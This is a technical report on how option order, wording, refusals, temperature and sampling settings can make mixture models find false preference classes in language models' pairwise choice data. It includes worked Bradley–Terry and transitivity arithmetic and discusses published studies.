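# False preference classes in language-model choice data: the effects of option order, wording, refusals and temperature

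## How a mixture model finds classes in a language model's choices

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. It answers a question by drawing words one at a time from probabilities it computes, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Researchers who want to know what a language model favours therefore ask each question many times and fit a statistical model to the counts. Sometimes a single ranking of the options fits the counts well. When it doesn't, some researchers use a mixture model, in which each choice (or each respondent) belongs to a hidden class and the choices in each class follow that class's own scores for the options. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted mixtures of this kind and interpreted the classes as a "parliament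 of thoughts" inside one language model.

The classes could also come from artifacts, which are patterns in the answers caused by how someone asked the question or sampled the reply, whatever the options contain. Artifacts change the tally too, and a mixture model can turn them into classes.

### From one question to a table of win rates

Take the question "Which person should be sacrificed?" with two candidates, an executive and an athlete. It goes back to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Chawla and colleagues put the question to seven language models, using 50 descriptions of pedestrians, which make 1,225 pairs. Each pair appeared under four wordings and in both orders, and each of these eight versions ran the same number of times. A script looked in every reply for the label of the chosen person and added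 one to that person's wins over the other. It threw away any reply without a valid label. (A "win" here means selection for sacrifice, so a high score is bad news for the pedestrian.)

If a language model gives 80 valid replies when choosing between the executive and the athlete, and 60 of them pick the executive, the win rate of the executive over the athlete is 0.75. Calculating the win rate for every pair gives a square table, and most of the analysis uses only this table.

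Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had built similar tables for 500 short descriptions of states of the world. They asked the model which of two options it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the two options and pooled the counts from both orders.

### One ordering: utility scores and the Bradley–Terry model

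An ordering is a consistent ranking of the options, from most to least preferred. A utility score turns the ranking into numbers: each option i gets a score s(i), and a higher score means a more preferred option. Since replies vary from run to run, the scores have to predict rates of choice. The Bradley–Terry model does this with

p(i over j) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(i)) + exp(s(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))

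The log-odds of choosing i over j equal the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a win rate of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The scale is the factor that multiplies all score differences. Doubling it doesn't change the ranking but makes the choices more consistent, so a win rate of 0.73 becomes 0.88.

A single ordering of this kind constrains the choices among any three options. The log-odds of i over k are the sum of the log-odds of i over j and of j over k, so if neither of those is negative, the sum is at least as large as the larger of the two. This means that if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i beats k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates, a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of odour choice in worms,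 sets out this rule and two weaker ones. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that the rate for i over k be at least as high as the smaller of the two rates, and weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it be at least one half. If i beats k less than half the time, the three options form a cycle.

A table can break the strong rule even if it holds only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy the rule, but by this they mean models that add independent noise from the same distribution to each option's score. Mazeika and colleagues use a looser model, in which each option has its own mean and variance. If A has mean 2 and standard deviation 3, while B and C have means 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3, then A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C only 75% of the time. The means form one ranking, but the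 strong rule fails by a wide margin because the answers about A are unusually noisy.

### Several orderings: the mixture formula

A mixture model gives each class k a weight w(k), with all weights adding up to 1, and its own set of scores. The overall win rate is the weighted average:

p(i over j) = sum over classes k of w(k) × p_k(i over j)

where p_k(i over j) is the Bradley–Terry probability under the scores of class k. (Some papers say "component" for class.) Chawla and colleagues add one term for indecision: within each class, with some probability, the answer is a fair coin flip.

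Two small examples show the effect of averaging. In both, every class follows its ranking without error, as it would if its scale were very large, to keep the arithmetic simple. ABC means that A ranks first, B second and C third.

| Win rate | ABC, BCA and CAB, weight 1/3 each | ABC with weight 0.6, CAB with weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2/3 | 1 |
| B over C | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| A over C | 1/3 | 0.6 |

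If three equally weighted classes rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, A beats B two times in three, because ABC and CAB both rank A above B. B beats C equally often because of ABC and BCA, and C beats A equally often because of BCA and CAB. The average preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each class is perfectly consistent. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with classes in place of voters.

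With two orderings there is no cycle. Both rank A above B, so A always beats B. They differ in where they place C, so A and B each beat C at a rate of 0.6. The majority ranking is ABC. But because A always beats B, strong stochastic transitivity would require A to always beat C, and the actual rate is 0.4 lower. An analyst who looks only for cycles would miss this violation.

Mixtures have limits of their own. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* sets out the main one for language models, an inequality that holds for any three options:

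p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1

Any ordering that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, so the weight on orderings that do both cannot exceed p(A over C). That weight is at least p(A over B) + p(B over C) − 1, so p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) cannot exceed 1. The three-way cycle reaches this limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A cycle in which every rate is 0.7 gives 1.1, so no mixture of orderings can produce it, regardless of the number of classes. Bradley–Terry classes obey the same inequality, because a Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to a probability distribution over orderings.

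Conversely, for up to five options, every table that meets the inequality matches some mixture of orderings, whatever process produced the table. With 50 options there are further constraints, but they too restrict only the win rates. A good fit therefore shows that several orderings could have produced the table, not that they did.

### Local independence, and who the respondent is

A mixture model assumes local independence, which means that once a respondent's class and its scores are known, one answer gives no further information about another. Under this assumption, any association between answers must come from uncertainty about the class. The probability of seeing two particular answers from the same respondent is the sum over classes of w(k) times the product of the two answers' probabilities in class k.

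In a survey, each respondent is a person who answers many questions, and a mixture model groups people with similar patterns of answers. Even then, a class may reflect a response style, such as a habit of agreeing or choosing extreme options regardless of the question. With a language model, researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent, and that decision determines what a mixture model can learn.

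The smallest unit that could count as a respondent is a single call, which consists of one request and one reply. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, explains that the service handles each request separately and that its only context is the list of messages sent with it. Each call can therefore be a fresh draw. Chawla and colleagues treat each call as a respondent, so their formula assigns a class anew for every comparison. Because no two answers share a respondent, the model can't use which answers occur together to find classes. The likelihood depends only on how often each option beat each other option, so all the evidence for classes comes from the pattern of win rates.

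*Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (Mao and Wu, 2020) discusses a case where the shape reveals nothing. If ABC and its reversal CBA are mixed in equal parts, every pair comes out at exactly one half, just as if each answer were a coin toss. Two answers from the same draw reveal the difference, because "A over B" always appears with "B over C", and "B over A" with "C over B", while coin tosses would produce all four combinations. Mao and Wu prove more generally that, for orderings without noise, recovering a mixture of k orderings takes groups of ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 comparisons from the same draw, which means pairs of answers for two or three orderings and triples for four to seven.

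Win rates from single calls can still be enough to identify two classes. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that win rates alone determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry classes when there are at least five options, apart from exceptional cases that together have measure zero. Counting unknowns helps explain the number five. Two classes over five options have nine unknowns (four free scores each, and one weight) and ten win rates, whereas four options leave seven unknowns and only six rates. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that an explicit counterexample rules out a guarantee for every set of scores. Two equally weighted classes with opposite scores are one exception, since every win rate is one half however large the scores are.

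The theorem also assumes that two Bradley–Terry classes produced the rates. The assumed S-shaped curve relating score differences to win rates provides the extra information for which Mao and Wu require grouped answers. If something else distorted the win rates, the fit will still return scores and weights.

A larger unit is the session, a single conversation in which earlier answers stay visible to the model. Answers then come in groups, so a mixture can be used to estimate whether sessions in which the model chooses A over B are also those in which it chooses B over C. However, local independence becomes doubtful, because a model that sees its earlier choice may repeat or balance it, creating an association between answers that doesn't come from a hidden class. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) varies whether the model sees its earlier trials. One condition uses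 a separate call for each trial, another adds the model's own previous trials to each new prompt, and a third presents a whole task in one prompt.

Separate calls grouped under one name do not form a session. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports repeated "administrations" of a 157-item questionnaire, but each item was sent as an independent request, so the answer to item 12 could not affect the answer to item 13. A mixture fitted to these administrations could detect differences between models, languages or prompts, but not a preference ordering that the model adopted at the start and kept to the end.

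The prompt can also be treated as the respondent, with all replies under one wording and one option order grouped together. A mixture model can then assign some prompts to one preference ordering and some to another. This is useful, but eight prompt versions give only eight respondents, even if each was run a thousand times. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication when an analyst treats dependent replies as independent participants. Lin uses the prompt condition as the unit of analysis in a study that varies prompts within one model, and the session or run in a test of repeated runs.

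### Where artifacts enter

Position bias is a tendency to choose the option in a given slot or with a given label, regardless of its content. In the extreme case, called position lock, the model chooses the same slot or letter even after the options swap places. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each pair in both orders equally often. Counterbalancing gives a locked pair a win rate of one half, but indifference and an equal mix of two opposite preference orderings also produce that rate. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a steady preference for one letter as the model's way of expressing indifference.

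Even trivial changes in wording can also affect a model's choices. Lin cites moral judgments that shifted when "Case 1" became "(A)". If different wordings push the scores in different directions, pooling the replies averages over several sets of scores, as the mixture formula does.

When a model refuses more often for some pairs, or when one particular person would lose, the remaining replies are not a fair sample of the choices it would have made if it had never refused.

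Temperature is a sampling setting that divides the model's log-odds, so higher values make its answers more random. For a one-letter reply under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the temperature halves the scale of the utilities, which lowers a choice rate of 0.88 to 0.73 without changing the ranking of the options.

### Why a class is not yet a subagent

A subagent is a part of a system with its own stable preferences that helps to cause the system's behaviour. A class, by contrast, is a list of scores with a weight, included because it helps to reproduce a table of choice data. Chawla and colleagues say in a footnote that the model behaves "as if" its choices came from preference orderings, and that they imply no mechanism. They also concede that their classes lack independent validation, and that noise correlated across comparisons could look the same as several classes.

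Psychologists have long used the same mathematics to model one person's choices. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tests whether each person's repeated choices among five items fit a mixture of orderings. The formula does not require several choosers within a person, and the paper explains the mixture as one person's ranking varying over time.

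When a language model replies with a single letter, no step clearly corresponds to drawing a class. The model computes one probability for "A" from the prompt, and the random draw comes afterwards. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, nothing before that draw could put the model in one class or another. This is less clear for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because its opening words are also drawn at random and could commit the rest of the answer to one preference ordering.

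## How option order and wording make one ordering look like several

A language model with a single ordering, or with no preference at all, can produce choices that a mixture model splits into classes. Position bias and differences in wording can both cause this. How position bias does so depends on how the experimenter groups the replies and whether the bias is equally strong for every pair. The numerical examples below were calculated for this report and are labelled "own arithmetic".

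In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing option i over option j is s(d), where d is the score of i minus the score of j and s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Position bias adds a term b, so the probability becomes s(d + b) when i comes first in the prompt and s(d − b) when i comes second. A positive b favours the first slot. With b = 2, a model that is indifferent between two options (d = 0) picks the first one s(2) ≈ 88% of the time. In a position lock, b is so large that the model picks the same slot whatever the value of d. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for language models that judge pairs of texts, with a separate b for each model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a similar term to its Bradley–Terry formula.

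### Sessions that differ only in option order

Suppose each session asks a model about all ten pairs of five options, and the analyst treats each session as a separate respondent. The model is indifferent between the options and always picks the one listed first. The lower-numbered option comes first in every pair in half of the sessions, and the higher-numbered option does in the other half.

In sessions that list the lower number first, the language model always picks the lower number, which gives the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the other sessions the ranking is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A mixture model will find two classes with opposite preferences, each with a weight of one half, even though the language model has no preferences among these options. It will also assign every session to its class with near certainty.

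Penalizing extra parameters and testing on new sessions do not catch this. A single class with equal scores gives each session a probability of (1/2)^10, while the two classes give it 1/2. Over 100 sessions the log-likelihoods are −693 and −69, and the penalty for the second class's five extra parameters is tiny compared with that gain. The two-class model also does well on new sessions, because one answer from a session predicts the other nine perfectly.

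Even a bias that doesn't determine every answer can make sessions with different option orders easy to tell apart. If b = 2 and the ten answers in a session are otherwise independent, the majority of them correctly indicates which order the session used about 998 times in 1,000.

This design counterbalances option order across sessions but keeps it fixed within each one, so order biases all the answers in a session in the same direction. If the experimenter instead randomizes the order separately for each question, the model is equally likely to choose either option, independently on each of the ten questions, and the two classes disappear.

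The pattern would be less clear with human respondents, who bring their own opinions to the questions. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a housing experiment that uses model sessions as survey respondents, notes that people keep their experiences and political identities even when the questionnaire doesn't mention them, whereas a model session gets an identity only from its prompt. Apart from random draws, two sessions with otherwise identical prompts and opposite option orders differ only in the order, so a class that coincides with the order probably reflects the order and not a separate preference.

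### A constant bias in data pooled over both orders

Most studies of repeated choices pool single calls over both orders. If the bias b is the same for every pair, the pooled win rate is

p = ½ [s(d + b) + s(d − b)]

Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and b = 2 (own arithmetic). A beats B 98.2% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, so the pooled rate is 74.1%. The pooled rate for B over C is the same. The gap between A and C is 4, so A beats C 99.8% of the time when A comes first and 88.1% when A comes second, for a pooled rate of 93.9%.

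A Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these three rates exactly. The rate of 0.741 for each neighbouring pair corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Doubling that gives a predicted rate of 0.891 for A over C, but the actual rate is 0.939. With equal numbers of replies for each pair, the best fit is 0.766 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.914 for A over C. The analyst therefore sees a misfit even though the language model has one ordering with fixed scores.

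The misfit arises because pooling flattens the curve more for close pairs than for distant ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that when two options are equally good, the slope of the pooled log-odds is multiplied by 1 − D², where D = tanh(b/2) is the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices. For b = 2 the factor is 0.42, so small differences in score look less than half as large as they are. For large gaps the slope returns towards 1 and the pooled log-odds fall about 1.3 short of the true gap, so no single change of scale can correct both small and large gaps.

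Cai and colleagues prove more generally that no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the pooled rates exactly, apart from exceptional values of the scores, if the bias is not zero and the data include all three pairs from some three options. They caution that the error can be small, because a modest bias acts almost like a change of scale. In the example above, a standard likelihood-ratio test would need about 250 replies per pair to have an even chance of rejecting the single ordering at the 5% level. A study with 50 options has far more triples in which to detect the same misfit.

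A mixture model could then add a class in this example. Two equally weighted Bradley–Terry classes reproduce all three rates if one has a gap of 0.23 between A and B and 2.51 between B and C, and the other has the two gaps swapped. Both classes rank the options ABC, but B nearly ties with A in one and with C in the other. The language model has one score for B and a bias towards the first slot, but a researcher might conclude that it has two scores for B.

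Three rates are too few to determine two classes, so this is only one of many solutions. The algebra shows only that one class does not fit the rates. With 50 options, a second class would have to improve the fit across 1,225 rates at once. Whether it improves the fit enough to justify adding it depends on the number of replies, the spread of the scores and how strongly the prior favours few classes.

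A constant position bias cannot by itself explain violations of strong stochastic transitivity in pooled language-model data. Cai and colleagues show that the pooled rate always rises with the score gap, d. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two, so the pooled rate of choosing A over C is at least as high as the rates for A over B and B over C.

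This protection requires equal numbers of valid replies in the two orders for every pair. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and b is again 2. With balanced orders, A beats B 0.611 of the time, and B beats C at the same rate (own arithmetic). But if nine in ten of the valid replies about A and C come from prompts that list C first, A beats C only 0.548 of the time, and the rule fails.

When the bias is constant, the analyst can avoid the misfit by averaging the log-odds of the two rates instead of the rates themselves. In the first example, the log-odds for A over B are 4 in one order and 0 in the other, and their average is 2, the true gap. For A over C they are 6 and 2, with an average of 4. The same replies then fit a single ordering perfectly. This method fails under a full lock, where one of the log-odds is plus infinity and the other is minus infinity.

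To do any of this, the analyst needs to know which option came first for each reply. Liu and colleagues therefore record the options in the order they were displayed. A table of total wins for each pair doesn't show this order. Knowing the order also allows a rough check for position bias. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that the probability of choosing i when i comes first and the probability of choosing j when j comes first should add up to 1, but position bias changes the sum. For A and B in the example, the sum is 0.982 + 0.5, or about 1.48.

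### The same bias in data from one order

An analyst who worries about pooling might decide to hold the order fixed. This makes a constant bias more visible and potentially more misleading.

In this example, options 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the model's true ranking is 3, 2, 1. The bias is 1.5, and the lower-numbered option is always listed first (own arithmetic).

| Pair, in order of display | Score gap | Log-odds with bias | Result |
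|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 beats 2 at 0.62 |
| 2, then 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 beats 3 at 0.62 |
| 1, then 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 beats 1 at 0.62 |

The bias is larger than the gap between neighbouring options but smaller than the gap between options 1 and 3, so the choices form a cycle. With this numbering, any constant bias larger than each of the two smaller gaps and smaller than their sum will also produce a cycle.

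A mixture of three equally weighted classes, with the rankings 123, 231 and 312, reproduces the cycle exactly if a coin toss replaces 26.5% of the answers in each class. The model that Chawla and colleagues fitted has a coin-toss term of this kind.

If the higher-numbered option always comes first, the bias favors the option the model already prefers. Option 2 then beats 1 at a rate of 0.92, 3 beats 2 at the same rate, and 3 beats 1 at 0.97, so the choices violate no form of transitivity. With the same scores and bias, the model passes a transitivity test under this fixed order but fails it under the other.

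Fixing the order therefore exposes position bias rather than removing it. As one check, Chawla and colleagues recomputed their transitivity violations within each fixed prompt and order. This rules out pooling over prompts and orders as the sole cause, but position bias can still produce violations within every fixed order. However, they also found violations in the pooled data, where a constant bias is harmless if the valid replies are balanced. To explain all the violations, position bias would have to vary between pairs.

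Data from a single order can still reveal the size of a constant bias. In the example, the log-odds of 1 over 2 and of 2 over 3 add up to 1.0, while the log-odds of 1 over 3 are −0.5. The difference is 1.5, which equals b.

Cai and colleagues give the general condition for separating the bias from the scores. The comparisons must connect all the options, and at least one closed loop of comparisons must have a total other than zero. Each step round the loop counts as plus 1 if it goes from the option shown first in the prompt to the option shown second, and minus 1 if it goes the other way. A pair shown in both orders forms a loop of two with a total of 2. Three options compared with one another form a loop of three, and three terms of plus or minus 1 cannot add up to zero. So any experiment that compares every pair among three or more options can estimate a constant bias, even if it shows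 each pair in only one order.

### A bias that differs from pair to pair

Counterbalancing protects much less well when the order bias differs between pairs. Suppose a model ranks three options 1, 2, 3. It picks 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 at a rate of 0.9 each, and its scores imply a rate of 0.988 for 1 over 3, but on that last pair it always picks whichever option comes first. Averaged over both orders, it picks 1 over 3 at a rate of 0.5. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.9, so the table violates the rule by 0.4 (own arithmetic), even though the model has only one ordering and the bias affects only one pair.

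A locked pair at 50% would look like indifference on its own, but here it looks like something stranger because it contradicts what the neighbouring pairs imply.

No mixture of orderings can fit this table exactly either, because the rates give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, and this sum cannot exceed 1 for any mixture. But a mixture comes much closer than a single ordering. The maximum-likelihood fits below are my own calculations and assume equal numbers of replies per pair.

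| | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 1 over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with one lock | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Best Bradley–Terry fit | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Best mixture of orderings | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The best mixture gives 63% weight to the ranking 123 and 18.5% each to 231 and 312. An analyst who compares the two fits would choose the mixture and report three classes. If the neighbouring rates are 0.75 or lower, the mixture can match the table perfectly, leaving no misfit that could reveal the lock. At exactly 0.75, the three weights are 50%, 25% and 25%.

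A lock can affect some pairs of options and not others. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave several models 18 dilemmas, each with two options, and presented each dilemma with the labels both ways round. In the standard setup, Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter both ways round on 11 of the dilemmas, but not on the other seven. Each dilemma had its own pair of options, so the experiment shows that a lock can vary between pairs, but it doesn't show that this variation breaks transitivity among three options.

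The harder requirement is that the model locks onto one slot for the pair with the widest gap. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that language-model judges' verdicts flip with option order mostly on close pairs. We would expect this if the model had a constant bias, b, toward the first slot. When sampling is nearly deterministic, the model picks the first option if b is larger than the score gap, and the better option otherwise. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives a stylised example with utilities of 5 and 5.1 and a boost of 0.2 for the first slot. Whichever option comes first wins, even though the model prefers one of them. With utilities of 5 and 6, the boost would not change the choice.

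If locks work this way, they will affect the pairs (1,2) and (2,3) before (1,3). The pooled rates are then 0.5, 0.5 and nearly 1, which is far from a Bradley–Terry pattern but does not violate strong stochastic transitivity. Brocai and Becker mainly observed this type of inconsistency, with two apparent ties and one clear preference, and it increased with the judges' sensitivity to order.

A lock or strong bias on a wide-gap pair therefore needs some further cause. There are at least three candidates.

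The difficulty of a comparison may not follow the gap in scores. Options 1 and 3 might differ in several respects that pull in opposite directions, while each is easy to compare with 2. In the Moral Machine, two particular pedestrians might be so hard to compare that the model chooses by position, even though its other choices put the two far apart. This is a conjecture. Brocai and Becker found some order flips on pairs that human raters placed far apart, but they suspect that the models treated those pairs as close. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) offers indirect support, since it finds that position bias varies with the feature on which a judge compares two items. The paper still uses one shared bias term, on the grounds that random presentation order stops the differences from distorting the scores much. That is a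 reasonable defence for the scores of a single ordering, but it doesn't extend to the shape of the win-rate table, which a mixture model has to explain.

The bias may also depend on the quality of the options. Yin and colleagues asked three models to choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room, in four tiers of quality. The models favoured the first slot when both options were good and the second when both were weak, though the tier at which they switched differed between models. Pooled data depend on the strength of the bias but not its direction, since p is the same for b and −b. A bias that changes direction gradually must pass close to zero, so its strength must vary with quality. Suppose that options 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and that the bias is zero for the pair (1,2) but 2 for the pair (1,3) (own arithmetic). Then 1 beats 2 at a rate of 0.88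 but beats 3 at only 0.81. This breaks the rule by 0.07 without any lock, but it requires the bias to change quickly with quality.

Finally, the labels may differ from pair to pair. To avoid favouring "A" over "B", Chawla and colleagues replaced these labels with random letters. Their pseudocode draws two letters for each pair of options before it goes through the prompts and orders. If each letter stays with its option when the order swaps, a model that favours some letters will favour the same option in every version of the question. With score gaps of 1, 1 and 2, a letter effect of 1.5 against option 1 on the widest pair lowers the rate at which the model chooses option 1 from 0.88 to 0.62, below the 0.73 of the neighbouring pairs (own arithmetic). Neither counterbalancing nor a fixed-order check would remove this effect, because the letters are the same in both orders. Their prose describes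 the letters as sampled "at inference time", which could also mean a fresh draw for every call, in which case the letter effects would average out. They mention the option of repeating the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on prompts and order.

### Wordings as hidden classes

Wording can produce classes more directly. Suppose A beats B at a rate of 0.9 under prompt 1 and 0.2 under prompt 2. If half of the replies come from each prompt, the pooled rate is 0.55, which looks like near indifference even though the model has a clear preference under each prompt.

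The pooled rate is the mixture formula with the prompts in place of the classes:

p = w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.2

The experimenter chooses w, the share of replies that come from prompt 1. If a headline result depends on A's share of wins, it also depends on w, because the model appears to prefer B when less than 43% of the replies come from prompt 1.

If the two prompts produce different Bradley–Terry scores and there are enough options to identify both sets, a mixture model fitted to the full table will recover them. The class weights will equal the two prompts' shares of the data, up to sampling error.

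If a third option, C, loses to B 90% of the time under both prompts, the Bradley–Terry scores imply that A beats C 98.8% of the time under prompt 1 and 69.2% under prompt 2 (own arithmetic).

| Share of prompt 1 | A over B | B over C | A over C | Violation of strong stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.9 | 0.766 | none |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.9 | 0.840 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.725 | 0.9 | 0.914 | none |

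At equal shares, A narrowly beats B, so it should beat C at least 90% of the time, but it does so only 84% of the time. This violation disappears at the other two shares. Whether the same model shows evidence against a single ordering therefore depends on how often the experimenter runs each prompt.

When a class comes from the prompts, its weight follows the prompts' shares in the design. An experimenter who has used two prompts equally often can test for this by running the study again with an 80:20 split. If the class weights move from 50:50 to about 80:20, the classes correspond to the prompts. If the weights stay where they were, the choice of prompt does not separate the classes. The experimenter can also check which prompt each reply came from. If the classes correspond to the prompts, nearly all the replies that the class model assigns to one class will come from one prompt, provided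 that the replies carry enough information to assign them.

Even without a second run, the share of replies from each prompt can suggest which class weights are suspicious. Chawla and colleagues' design gives four prompts equal shares, so two classes that differ only by a feature shared by half of the prompts would have weights of one half each. If one prompt differed from the other three, the weights would be one quarter and three quarters. A match is only weak evidence of false classes, since two real orderings could also have equal weights. The lack of a match is also weak evidence against them, because discarded replies change the effective shares, the prior shifts the weights, and a wording that changes the scores for only some options may not produce a clean class.

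*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* recommends that researchers combine results from several prompts, or cross all the prompt features, because a single prompt may give an unrepresentative answer. This standard advice is sound for estimating an average, but it adds variation that can appear as extra classes in a mixture model unless the analyst records the prompt and includes it in the model.

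### Paraphrases, tasks and roles

A class that follows the prompts may be false, depending on what changed between them. One test is whether a person with settled preferences would have any reason to answer the two prompts differently.

A person with consistent preferences would give the same answer to a question and a pure paraphrase of it. In their joke experiment, Chawla and colleagues ask for the same judgement with "Select the funnier one" and "Determine which joke is funnier". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) uses equally neutral format changes. One version of a question about the importance of religion lists the answers from "very important" to "not at all important", and another reverses the list. Another pair of versions asks for either the number of the answer or its full text. If changes like these split a model's choices into two classes, the classes are artifacts of the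 wording or format.

Wording can change a model's answers even when the task stays the same. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that words such as "more", "less" and "equal" pull models' answers to logically equivalent maths problems towards the word in the question. A preference study could have a similar problem if it asked which pedestrian to save in one prompt and which to sacrifice in another. Suppose a model tends to name the more vividly described pedestrian whichever question it is asked. Once the analyst has reversed the coding of the "sacrifice" question, vivid pedestrians would be at the top of the ordering from the "save" prompt and at the bottom of the other, so a single tendency would look like two classes with opposed moral views.

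When a prompt changes the task, a model should be expected to rank the options differently. "Which joke is funnier?" and "Which joke suits a family dinner?" call for different rankings. Assigning the model a role also changes the task. Two of the four joke prompts in Chawla and colleagues' study give the model the role of a comedian, and the other two assign no role. One comedian prompt describes a comedian "with refined taste in humor", while the other describes long experience of evaluating material for stand-up shows. These two descriptions could easily favour different jokes.

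If classes follow these roles, the difference between them is real in that the model's choices depend on the context, and it may well repeat in a new experiment. But it is weak evidence that several preference orderings compete inside the model. An actor who can play both a miser and a philanthropist doesn't have two sets of values. In such a case, the experimenter determines the ordering by choosing the prompt. The "parliament of thoughts" would require the ordering to vary while the prompt, option order and labels all stay the same.

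## How temperature, repeated sampling, refusals and earlier answers add classes

Even if every call uses the same prompt, option order and labels, a mixture model can split the choices of a language model with a single preference ordering into several classes. The runs may differ in temperature, and repeated draws may hold less information than their number suggests. Refusals can remove some choices more often than others, and earlier answers in a session can influence later ones. A mixture model whose assumptions are slightly wrong may also need more classes as the data grow.

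### Temperature changes the scale

For a one-letter reply under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate at temperature T is

p = s(gap / T)

where the gap is the difference between the two scores at a temperature of 1, and s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as before.

| Sampling | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| T = 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| T = 2 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Half of the replies at T = 0.5, half at T = 2 | 0.752 | 0.857 |
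| One Bradley–Terry class that matches 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.902 |

Temperature changes only the scale of the scores, so a single Bradley–Terry class fits the data from any one temperature. It no longer fits when an analyst pools runs at different temperatures. If options A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the pooled rate is 0.752 for A over B and for B over C. A single class would then give 0.902 for A over C, but the actual pooled rate is 0.857 (own arithmetic).

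With enough options, a mixture model can recover two classes from such data, one with scores twice as large as the originals and one with scores half as large. Both classes rank the options identically and differ only in how consistent the choices are, so they should not be described as two sets of values. Researchers who study human choices face the same confound between scale and taste. In a plot of one class's scores against the other's, the options should lie on a straight line. With limited data, the points will scatter around that line, because the gaps between scores in the high-temperature class are small and sampling error can reorder neighbouring options. Two rankings that disagree only about close options may therefore reflect the same ordering at two scales.

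Pooling temperatures makes A beat C less often than the neighbouring rates imply, whereas the constant position bias in the earlier example made A beat C more often. The coin-flip term in the model that Chawla and colleagues fitted can account for much of this misfit. A single class in which 21.5% of answers are coin flips reproduces all three pooled rates above exactly. For a gap of 3, however, that class predicts 0.884 and the pooled rate is 0.908, so with more options some misfit remains that a second class could fit.

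As with a constant position bias, pooling violates strong stochastic transitivity only if the mix of temperatures differs between pairs. If the neighbouring pairs (A and B, B and C) were sampled at T = 0.5 and the pair A and C at T = 2, the rates would be 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73. The last rate is 0.15 below the minimum that strong stochastic transitivity allows.

Chawla and colleagues sampled each model at the default temperature in its configuration, so none of this explains the classes they found within a single model. Temperature matters more for comparisons between models, because two models with the same scores but different default temperatures would differ in scale, and possibly in their estimated share of coin flips.

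Other sampling settings distort the curve in ways that a change of scale cannot describe. Many systems use a top-p cut-off, which keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a set total and discards the rest. With a cut-off of 0.8, an option with a probability of 0.73 can still lose to its rival, but an option with a probability of 0.88 exceeds the cut-off alone and is always chosen. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C then give rates of 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 1 for A over C. A mixture of the rankings ABC, ACB and BAC, with weights of 46%, 27% and 27%, reproduces these rates exactly (own arithmetic), so an analyst would find three classes in data produced by one ordering at one temperature.

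### When the model reasons before it answers

The formula p = s(gap/T) assumes that the answer is the first thing the model draws. A model that reasons first may draw hundreds of words before it reaches the answer, and temperature affects each of those draws. The win rate becomes

p(i over j) = sum over reasoning texts r of P(r) × P(i given r)

Once the model's reasoning reaches a conclusion, the final letter is usually almost certain, so most of the randomness is in the reasoning text.

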